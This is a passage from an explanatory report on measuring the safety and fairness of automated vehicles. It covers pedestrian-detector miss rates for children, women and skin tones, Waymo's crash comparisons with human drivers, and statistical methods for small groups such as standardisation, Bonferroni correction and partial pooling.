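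Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as adult or child, and a third settled disagreements. The two labellers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80 for every dataset (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Skin tone labels already existed for one dataset, from the United States, so the skin tone results come from that dataset alone. The labels covered age for 20,115 people, sex for 16,070 and skin tone for 3,513.

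The measure was the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. A detector marks each person it finds with a rectangle, and a person counts as found if that rectangle overlaps the correct one by more than half. The overlap is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rates were:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
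|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The largest gap by far is between children and adults. All eight detectors missed children more often, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Children take up less of the image, and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the photographs. The gap doesn't seem to come from the much larger number of adults in the test data, because it held when Li and colleagues cut the number of adults to a fifth.

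Whether darkness makes the age gap worse depends on the measure. The difference between the miss rates for children and adults grows from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night, but the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.7. The difference seems more relevant to safety because it reflects how many additional children are missed. The night figures for children are rough because they are based on only about 70 children.

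Over all the photographs, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20.1 points. This is smaller than both the daytime gap and the night gap because only about 12% of the children appear in night photographs, compared with about 26% of the adults, so night misses add more to the adults' overall rate. Anyone who saw only the overall gap would underestimate how much worse the detectors are at finding children in either condition.

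Sex made almost no difference to detection by day. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The average gap of 3.4 percentage points was small compared with the effect of darkness, which roughly doubled the miss rate for both sexes. However, a test that used only daytime photographs would not have revealed the gap between the sexes.

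The lack of a statistically significant gap can be misleading when the sample is small. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors had no significant age gap in rainy photographs, although all four had one in dry weather. But for one of the three, PRNet, the gap was slightly wider in rain (21.7 points) than in dry weather (20.4 points). The rainy photographs appear to contain only about 20 labelled children, and with so few, only a very large gap would be significant.

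#### The revised result for skin tone

The first version of the paper, in 2023, reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. The revised versions reported that detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 0.44 percentage points. Anyone who cites this study as evidence of a large skin-tone gap is using the outdated figure.

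Averaging the same results differently can't explain the revision. The largest gap against darker-skinned people for any detector is now 3.39 points, so no weighting of the eight detectors could produce the earlier figure of 7.52. The miss rates themselves must have changed, which suggests a change in the photographs, labels, detector settings or scoring, but the final figures don't show which.

The new average also hides differences between detectors, which partly cancel out. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, while three of the four specialised ones missed darker-skinned people more often. The study found no consistent disadvantage for darker-skinned people in one American dataset with 789 of them, but it seems wrong to conclude from this that skin tone never affects detection.

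The study tested public research models on single photographs. A car's own system gets many images of the same person as it approaches, may combine them with radar, and can brake in time even if it misses the person in the first few images. Miss rates also varied widely among the eight detectors. At night, Faster R-CNN missed 7% of adults and 34% of children, while PRNet missed 73% and 93%. The gaps between adults and children are a good reason to test production cars with child dummies in the dark, but they aren't estimates of how often those cars would hit a child.

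### How a standard score can hide dangerous misses

Li and colleagues counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking the view. Researchers usually rank detectors on a version of this subset, which they call "reasonable". These limits make labelling reliable, but they can exclude someone directly in front of the car whose legs are behind an obstacle. The subset also includes many people too far away to be in immediate danger.

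The usual score on this subset is the log-average miss rate. A detector attaches a confidence score to each person it reports, and the engineer chooses how confident it must be before a report counts. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. The score takes the miss rate at nine thresholds, chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image, and forms their geometric mean:

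LAMR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln MR_i]

where MR_i is the miss rate at threshold i. A geometric mean gives a lot of influence to low values. The geometric mean of 1% and 25%, for example, is 5%, while the ordinary average is 13%. A car uses one threshold at a time, and the score may say little about performance at that threshold.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists ten published detectors that score between 8.7% and 11.0% on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, a standard dataset. Nine of them also have results on people who are less than 65% visible, where the scores run from 32.6% to 53.3%. This harder category includes people stepping out from behind a parked van, and a ranking on the reasonable subset doesn't measure how well detectors find them.

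Feifel and colleagues propose a score for the pedestrians closest to the car. They first set aside people who are mostly hidden by objects or by other people. They then calculate that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop, allowing for a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a slippery road and a safety margin. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the images. Any clearly visible person at least that tall counts as foreground. Of the 1,617 clearly visible people in the test images, 348 were in the foreground and 1,269 in the background, so the standard score mostly reflects distant pedestrians.

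They also treat false alarms differently. A second rectangle around a real person is mostly harmless, but a detection with no pedestrian nearby, which they call a ghost detection, could make the car brake for nothing. Their final score measures missed foreground pedestrians at thresholds that allow a fixed number of ghost detections. They trained four designs of detector 11 times each, with different random starting values, and the average scores were as follows (lower is better):

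| Design | Standard score | Foreground score, counting only ghost detections |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The designs that came second and last on the standard score swap places on the foreground score. The uncertainty ranges of the top two designs on the foreground score overlap, so a developer who cared about nearby pedestrians might reasonably choose either, although the standard score makes one look far better.

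The researchers also looked for a threshold at which a detector finds everyone in the foreground. Seven of the 44 detectors missed somebody even at the lowest threshold, although the worst missed only 0.29%, or one person out of 348. Finding everyone also produces false alarms, and even the detector that did best on this measure produced about one ghost detection for every two images. A car processes many images a second, so it would have to filter out nearly all of these ghost detections by checking whether they persist from one image to the next.

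CityPersons contains only daytime photographs, so a good foreground score doesn't show whether a detector finds nearby people in the dark. The foreground cutoff depends on the car's speed. With the same assumptions, a car at 45 mph needs about 84 metres to stop, and an adult at that distance is about 50 pixels tall. Most American pedestrians killed at night die on fast roads, where nearly everyone counted as background would already be too close for the car to stop.

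## Comparing rates fairly: exposure, vulnerability and the system's own errors

Every car on a test track meets the same dummy in the same light, but on public roads an automated car and the human drivers around it use different streets at different hours. An overall crash rate is an average weighted by how much driving is done on each kind of road, so the automated car can look safer overall while being more dangerous on every kind of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

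### Simpson's paradox and standardisation

Take an invented automated car and the human drivers in the same region, with rates in crashes per million km:

| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Share of distance on easy roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 1.1 | 5.5 | 95% | 1.32 |
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 5.0 | 70% | 2.20 |

The overall crash rates are 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 5.5 = 1.32 for the car and 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 5.0 = 2.20 for the humans. The car's overall rate is 40% lower because it does less of its driving on hard roads, but its rate is 10% higher than the humans' on both easy and hard roads. If the humans had driven the car's mix of roads, their rate would have been 1.20, which is 0.12 lower than the car's.

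Direct standardisation removes the effect of the routes by applying one common mix of roads to both drivers. The analyst picks standard shares s_k that add up to 1 and calculates, for each driver,

R* = Σ s_k r_k

With the humans' mix of roads, the car's rate is 0.70 × 1.1 + 0.30 × 5.5 = 2.42, compared with 2.20 for the humans. With the car's mix, the rates are 1.32 and 1.20, and with half of each road type, they are 3.30 and 3.00. The car's rate is 10% higher every time because it is 10% higher on both kinds of road.

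The choice of mix matters when the car is better on one kind of road and worse on the other. If its rates were 0.5 on easy roads and 6.0 on hard ones, it would be 35% better than humans on its own mix, 2% better on theirs and 8% worse on an even split. The car's mix is appropriate for judging whether it has prevented crashes on the trips it has made, and the humans' mix for estimating what would happen if it took over all their driving. Anyone who publishes only one of these figures should at least include the car's and humans' rates on each kind of road.

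The car's mix is also more practical to use because it requires only the car's mileage on each kind of road and the human crash rates, which come from thousands of crashes. The humans' mix requires a separate crash rate for the car on hard roads, where a new system may have had only two or three crashes. If the car has driven 95 million km on easy roads and 5 million on hard ones, human drivers would have had 95 × 1.0 + 5 × 5.0 = 120 crashes over the same distance, compared with the car's 132. Studies of driverless taxis mostly use this method.

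Standardisation corrects only for the conditions that the analyst has separated. If the car drives hard roads by day and people drive them at night, their hard-road rates average over different mixes of conditions, and the paradox can recur within that category.

### Matching the human benchmark to the driving

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. For the benchmark, it takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is the same calculation that gave 120 crashes above, but with neighbourhoods instead of road types.

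*Rise of the machines*, a separate preprint by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It also left out freeways, but it compared Waymo with all human driving in each urbanised area (the continuous built-up region around a city), without weighting neighbourhoods.

The two benchmarks can be checked against each other. Waymo raises its human injury rate because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Multiplying by 0.68 roughly undoes that correction, and the results are human injury crashes per million miles:

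| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo's benchmark and the other study's agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. The years differ slightly, but geography is the more likely cause, since Waymo's figure describes dense city streets and the other includes a large suburban region. Waymo's is probably the better match for where its cars go. Still, its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on a weighting that the other study did not use.

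The two sides of a comparison also have to count the same events. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes at all. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues instead read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They classed 159 (22%) of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies as "yes" or "maybe", and counted both. These judgements are subjective but have some support, since police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

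A less obvious mismatch is between crashes and crashed vehicles. Police in the United States recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. As Waymo points out, comparing its rate with the figure of 1.9 would make a fleet that drove as well as people look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

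Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, because the official estimates don't break mileage down by hour. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. If they do a smaller share, the comparison overstates that advantage.

Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That is right for measuring change from how people drive now, but an automated car could beat either benchmark and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. A crash rate for sober, attentive people is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It is easier to compare automated cars with people driving newer cars. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its property damage claims were 88% lower than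 those of human drivers overall and 86% lower than those of people driving recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap.

### What the driverless-car studies found

Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The results by city, in crashes per million miles, were:

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
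|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes, so it is very weak evidence. The overall human rate is weighted by where people drive, but more than half of Waymo's miles in the study were in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to about 3.8 and the reduction from 68% to 67%, so the mix of cities hardly matters here.

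Human drivers in San Francisco appear to crash half as often as those in Phoenix, but they have nearly as many injury crashes per mile. This suggests fewer minor crashes are reported to police in San Francisco. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold, at $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California. The 35% figure may therefore be too low. The same study gives a 76% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco.

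The result also doesn't extend to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two companies' driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers and Cruise crashed much more often, so an average over the two companies would have described neither. Cruise had driven only about three-quarters of a million miles without a driver, and it stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

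#### Results by type of crash

In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly less frequent. Waymo has continued the comparison with the same method, and by June 2026 its cars had been in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

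Waymo also reports injury crashes for three groups of vulnerable road users, regardless of fault. It doesn't report intervals for these groups, so the table adds 95% intervals calculated from the counts, treating the benchmark as exact. The next section explains how such intervals work.

| Group | Waymo crashes with injuries | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
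| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Teoh and colleagues had only 1 pedestrian crash, 3 cyclist crashes and 1 motorcyclist crash in their sample. Their ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 0.24 for pedestrians (interval 0.03 to 1.69), 1.19 for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69) and 0.40 for motorcyclists (0.06 to 2.81). All three intervals include 1, so the data don't show a clear difference between Waymo and human drivers. The intervals account for chance but not for a poor benchmark, which seems the bigger worry. Companies must also report any incident involving a vulnerable road user, however minor, which may slightly inflate Waymo's rate.

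Their human rates are more useful than their Waymo counts because the rates provide a second benchmark for the 271.3 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes, 14 cyclist crashes and 14 motorcyclist crashes over that distance. Compared with these figures, Waymo's reductions would be 69%, 34% and 42%, and only the first would be statistically significant. The true reductions are probably closer to Waymo's figures, because the second benchmark leaves out unreported crashes and includes suburbs where few people walk or cycle. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians holds with either benchmark, but the evidence for cyclists and motorcyclists depends more on which one is used.

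#### Empty cars

Fewer people can be injured in a crash when one of the cars is empty. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody in it. About 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang found that 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap, since the injury rate was 44% when the driverless car was occupied.

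Empty seats prevent some injuries, which is a real benefit, but they also mean that the injury rate doesn't measure only how well the car drives. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deploys, the same as its reduction in injury crashes. Empty seats also can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists.

Empty miles affect which measure of exposure to use. A taxi drives empty between passengers, and those miles add traffic without carrying anyone. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't publish mileage by occupancy, so the actual rate per mile with a passenger is unknown.

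All these comparisons, including the one by IIHS, depend on Waymo's own account of its mileage. As Lin and colleagues observe, the operator usually has the best exposure data and also an interest in the result. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they cannot easily check the mileage.

### Comparisons that need no mileage

Most operators publish no mileage, and nobody publishes mileage by lighting, so some researchers have compared automated vehicles' crashes directly with human drivers' crashes instead of comparing rates per mile. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 human accidents from California police records. As mentioned earlier, it estimated that automated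 vehicles had accidents at 5.25 times the human frequency at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times in turns.

Besides its mixture of vehicles, the design has the weakness that both samples consist entirely of accidents, so neither shows how much driving took place at dusk. If the companies' vehicles did a larger share of their driving at dusk than other people's did, a larger share of their accidents would happen then, even if they handled dusk normally.

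Waymo's crashes show how misleading it can be to compare shares of crashes instead of crash rates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Waymo could still be safer than human drivers at night, because its overall crash rate is about a third of theirs. If its cars did the same share of their driving in the dark as people do, its crash rate would be about 52% below the human rate in the dark and about 74% below in the light. For the night-time rates to be equal, Waymo's share of night driving would have to be half that of human drivers, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. Waymo's advantage may well be smaller at night, but that is different from being worse than human drivers. The dawn and dusk result can't be tested in these data, which group those hours with daylight.

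Jang asks only whether crashes, once they occur, are of different types when the car is driverless. The paper compares federal crash reports, which cover every operator, with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the written accounts into standard crash types. Because companies report far smaller incidents than drivers do, Jang repeated the analysis under several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

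Two differences passed. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). Several others failed. Driverless cars at first seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but only because operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted a tow as a sign of severity only if the other vehicle needed it, no reversing crashes were left.

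Jang also applied quasi-induced exposure, the method that Cicchino used, to rear-end crashes. Driverless cars hit the other vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers the ratio is 1 by definition, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio would make them look safer than they are, although Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

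The language model is a weak point. It assigned the right crash type in about 74% of the cases Jang could check. The accounts it classifies are written by the operators, and it correctly classified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact records showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result. The finding on turns is less secure because the records can't confirm which way the vehicles were heading.

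Even if every crash were coded perfectly, the mix of crash types would not give the rate of each type. For any type, the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the rates for that type divided by the ratio of the overall rates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, crashes in which another car hits the vehicle from behind make up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human ones, yet Waymo's rate of them is 40% lower than the human rate. Their share is nearly double because Waymo's overall crash rate is 68% lower (0.60 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 1.9). Conversely, a fleet that crashed twice as often as people in every way would have the same mix as people, so Jang's method would not detect a problem.

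### What a remaining gap means

A gap between two groups may have little to do with the system even after an analyst has matched the conditions. Waymo's reduction is 93% for pedestrians and 82% for motorcyclists, and chance alone could explain that difference. If it were real, it could reflect motorcyclists' own behavior, since a motorcycle can run into a stationary car. Across all the companies in Teoh and colleagues' study, the automated vehicle struck the other road user in only 3 of 20 police-reportable crashes involving vulnerable road users.

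Separate measurements can distinguish the effects of exposure, frailty and collisions that the system might have avoided. Suppose older pedestrians suffer 4 injuries per 10 million encounters with automated cars and younger pedestrians suffer 2. These rates already account for exposure because they are per encounter. If the older group has 5 collisions per 10 million encounters and 80% cause injury, while the younger group has 4 and 50% cause injury, then the older group's injury rate is twice as high because it has 1.25 times as many collisions and each is 1.6 times as likely to cause injury. Only the difference in collision rates could come from the cars' perception or planning.

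Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a gap between groups in the system's own error rate is ambiguous. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, and find that the best possible model would not, in general, perform equally well for all groups.

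In a hypothetical diagnosis task, the best possible model misdiagnoses 5% of patients with clear symptoms and 50% of patients with ambiguous ones. If 80% of one group and 40% of another have clear symptoms, the model's error rates are 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% for the first group and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32% for the second. Retraining won't help the second group. Doctors would need a better test for the ambiguous cases. Without one, engineers could equalize the error rates only by making the model worse for the first group.

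Equal results can be just as misleading. Suppose a detector misses 10% of wheelchair users and 10% of people on foot, but the wheelchair users in the test were 10 metres from the camera and the people on foot were 40 metres away. The detector should have missed far fewer of the wheelchair users, so the equal rates are evidence of a fault.

#### Checking what explains the gap

The main check that Pfohl and colleagues propose is a form of standardisation. The analyst chooses a variable that might explain the gap and reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in group a. If E_a is the group's measured error rate and M_a is the reweighted population's, the test statistic is

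T_a = E_a − M_a

In the medical example, reweighting everyone so that 40% have clear symptoms gives an error rate of 32%, the same as the second group's. T is therefore zero, and the mix of symptoms explains the gap. A T clearly different from zero would mean that something besides the mix of symptoms affects the gap.

The variable to choose depends on how the groups differ:

| Reweight by | T should be zero if |
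|---|---|
| The features that the model uses | Groups have different mixes of features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome |
| The true outcome | The outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have similar features |
| The model's risk score | People with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group |

The first two rows hold for models that aren't given a person's group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the control variable from knowledge of how the data arose, and publishing the controlled result beside the ordinary one. They also compare a model that is given each person's group with one that isn't. If including the group improves the predictions, people with the same recorded features have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, so those features leave out relevant information.

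In a test of these checks on US census data, the recorded features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The features generally did not explain much of the difference when a model predicted whether someone had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group.

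A very poor model can have a T of zero, and so pass the first check, if it is equally poor for everyone with the same features. In Li and colleagues' photographs, reweighting by height in pixels might remove the whole gap between children and adults. Engineers could then work on detecting small figures, with more training images or a sharper camera, but the reweighting itself would not make the cars any less likely to miss a child. The check also fails when few people in one group share the features of the other. Hardly anyone on foot has the outline of a wheelchair user, so reweighting people on foot cannot show how well the detector should perform on wheelchair users.

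The argument about the best possible model probably applies less to pedestrian detection than to medicine. A patient's future is uncertain even with perfect records, whereas a person is either in the road or not, and in daylight a good detector should find nearly everyone close to the car. At night a camera may capture too little light for any software to find someone, but the manufacturer chose the camera, and radar or better headlights could still prevent the error. A safety engineer should therefore ask what the best affordable system could do, not only what the best software could do with the sensors already fitted.

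#### When the data are a biased sample

Every check so far assumes that the data represent the people and situations of interest. Selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to enter the data, can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one. Suppose the police hear about 90% of pedestrian injuries in one neighbourhood and 45% in another. If both have 10 injuries per million miles, the recorded rates are 9 and 4.5, which shows a gap that doesn't exist. If the true rates are 10 and 20, both recorded rates are 9, which hides a twofold gap. Reweighting doesn't help, because the weights also leave out the unrecorded cases.

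The damage depends on what determines selection. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if selection depends only on the recorded features or on the group, the best model that knows each person's group still predicts correctly for the full population. Oversampling night photographs is harmless in this sense. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model's risk scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If selection depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, as in the police example, the same score can mean different things in different groups, and no one can detect the problem from the sample alone.

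Correcting for what the data leave out requires outside information. Waymo applies the national estimate of unreported injury crashes to every city, but acknowledges that the real share may differ between places. A local estimate would be better, and separate local estimates for each group of road users would be better still. Researchers could make these estimates by matching police reports to hospital admissions in the same city, which would also count injured cyclists who never called the police.

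## Estimating risk in small groups

Matching roads, hours and reporting rules makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't make up for too few tests in a group. Breaking results down by group leaves less data for each one, and when failures are rare, a small group may have no recorded failures even if the system is unsafe for it.

### What a breakdown costs in certainty

Suppose a system passes 20,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, and for small p it is about

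p = 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 20,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.015%. A group that makes up 5% of those tests has had only 1,000, so its bound is 0.3%, 20 times as high. If the developer kept drawing tests in the same proportions, it would take 400,000 tests in total, with no failures in the group, to bring the group's bound down to 0.015%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so a single failure in the group's 1,000 tests would raise its bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

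The intervals for Waymo's crashes in the previous section come from applying the same reasoning at both ends. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. A long-run average of 2.8 would produce 7 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 14.4 would produce 7 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these averages by 93 gives 3% and 15.5% of the human number, a reduction of between 84% and 97%.

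The 0.3% bound assumes that each of the group's 1,000 tests is a separate piece of evidence. If the tests come from 50 people with 20 tests each, and the system either always or never fails a given person, the evidence amounts to 50 tests and the bound rises to about 6%. Real cases fall between these two bounds, so an evaluator should report the number of people as well as the number of tests.

Comparing two groups usually takes more data than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

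n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, which is the 80% chance of detection. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 tests in each group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. A much larger comparison group helps a little. If it supplies 95% of the tests, telling 1% from 2% takes about 1,600 tests in the small group, but about 32,000 in total.

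Frequent failures are far easier to compare. Pedestrian detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults at night, and by the same formula, fewer than 60 people in each group would be enough to detect that gap. Li and colleagues' night photographs included about 70 children, enough to detect a gap of that size but too few to measure it precisely. With 70 children, a single detector's miss rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

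### False alarms and the worst-looking group

If an evaluator tests 20 groups that don't differ, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test shows a difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If the 576 cells from the earlier short list of pedestrian features didn't differ either, she should expect about 29 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each difference has to be significant at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 4,400 tests in each group instead of 2,300, which is a good reason to keep the list of groups short.

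The group with the highest measured failure rate also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose all 20 groups have a true failure rate of 1% and 100 tests each. The highest measured rate will average about 3.2%, because the evaluator has picked the group with the worst luck. In 31% of such evaluations, at least one group will have four or more failures. With 1,000 tests each, the highest measured rate will still average about 1.6%.

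The cleanest correction is to test the worst-looking group again and estimate its rate from the new tests alone. The first results are then used only to choose the group, so any bad luck in them doesn't affect the estimate. If new tests are impossible, the evaluator can split the data before looking at it, then use one half to find the worst group and the other half to estimate its rate. This works badly for small groups because splitting leaves even less data on each one.

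The reverse error occurs when a developer picks the best-looking option, because its measured risk tends to be too low. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) studied a system that silences false heart alarms in intensive care, and wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be genuine. One procedure tried 59 settings and chose the most permissive one that met the limit on the calibration data. On new data, 10 of 15 runs exceeded the limit. Requiring an exact upper bound on the share of genuine alarms to be below 5%, without correcting for the number of settings, reduced this to 3 of 14 runs. With a Bonferroni correction for the number of settings, none of the 14 runs that found an acceptable setting exceeded the limit, but the system silenced 57% of false alarms instead of 83%.

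They also projected that, for every run to find an acceptable setting at the 5% limit, they would need about 2,000 labelled alarms when choosing among 59 settings and about 4,000 when choosing among 885, but they had only 1,555.

### Partial pooling

A group's own failure rate is unbiased but noisy, while the overall rate is precise but ignores any difference between groups. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

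estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × m, with w = t² / (t² + v)

Here y is the group's own rate, m is the overall rate, t is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups, and v is the variance in y due to chance. The group's own data get a high weight when the true rates differ widely between groups or when the group has had many tests.

In this example, a group fails 4 of 100 tests, the overall failure rate is 1%, and true rates vary across groups with a standard deviation of t = 1 percentage point. The variance due to chance in the group's observed rate is v = 0.04 × 0.96 / 100 = 0.000384, and t² = 0.0001, so the weight on that rate is w = t² / (t² + v) = 0.0001 / 0.000484 = 0.21. The group's estimated failure rate is 0.21 × 4% + 0.79 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

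That answer depends on which failure rate is used to calculate v. The calculation used the group's own rate of 4%. With the overall rate of 1%, v would have been 0.000099, w would have been 0.50 and the estimate would have been 2.5%. The higher estimate is probably better here, because using a group's own rate wrongly implies that a group with no failures has no uncertainty. A model that treats the failures as counts, with true rates following a beta distribution with the same mean and spread, also gives 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5%. If the acceptable limit is 2%, the group passes when v is calculated from its own rate and fails when v is calculated from the overall rate.

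The spread t must also be estimated from the data. The variance of the measured rates is roughly the true variance between groups plus the variance from chance. If 20 groups with 100 tests each have measured rates with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and chance alone would produce 1.0, the true spread is about √(1.4² − 1.0²) = 1.0 point.

Partial pooling also makes the worst-looking group look less extreme. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a health data paper, uses it because separate estimates can exaggerate differences, especially in small or noisy groups. Clinical trials face the same problem when researchers ask whether a drug works equally well in 10 to 30 types of patient. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports that pooling methods have substantially lower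 squared error than separate estimates in simulations, and that evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests they can also predict results better.

#### When pooling hides a group in danger

A method that lowers average error across groups can still have a large error for one group. Suppose there are 20 groups of equal size, and the true failure rate is 4% for wheelchair users and 1% for each of the other 19. The overall rate is 1.15%, and the standard deviation of the true rates is only about 0.65 points because 19 of them are identical. If 4 of 100 tests with wheelchair users fail, the method pulls their estimate down to about 1.9%, less than half the true rate, because the small spread makes it give more weight to the overall rate.

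More data from the group solves this. If its measured rate stays at 4%, with the overall rate of 1% and the spread of 1 point from the earlier case, the estimates are:

| Tests in the group | Failures | Estimate using the group's own rate for v | Estimate using the overall rate for v |
|---|---|---|---|
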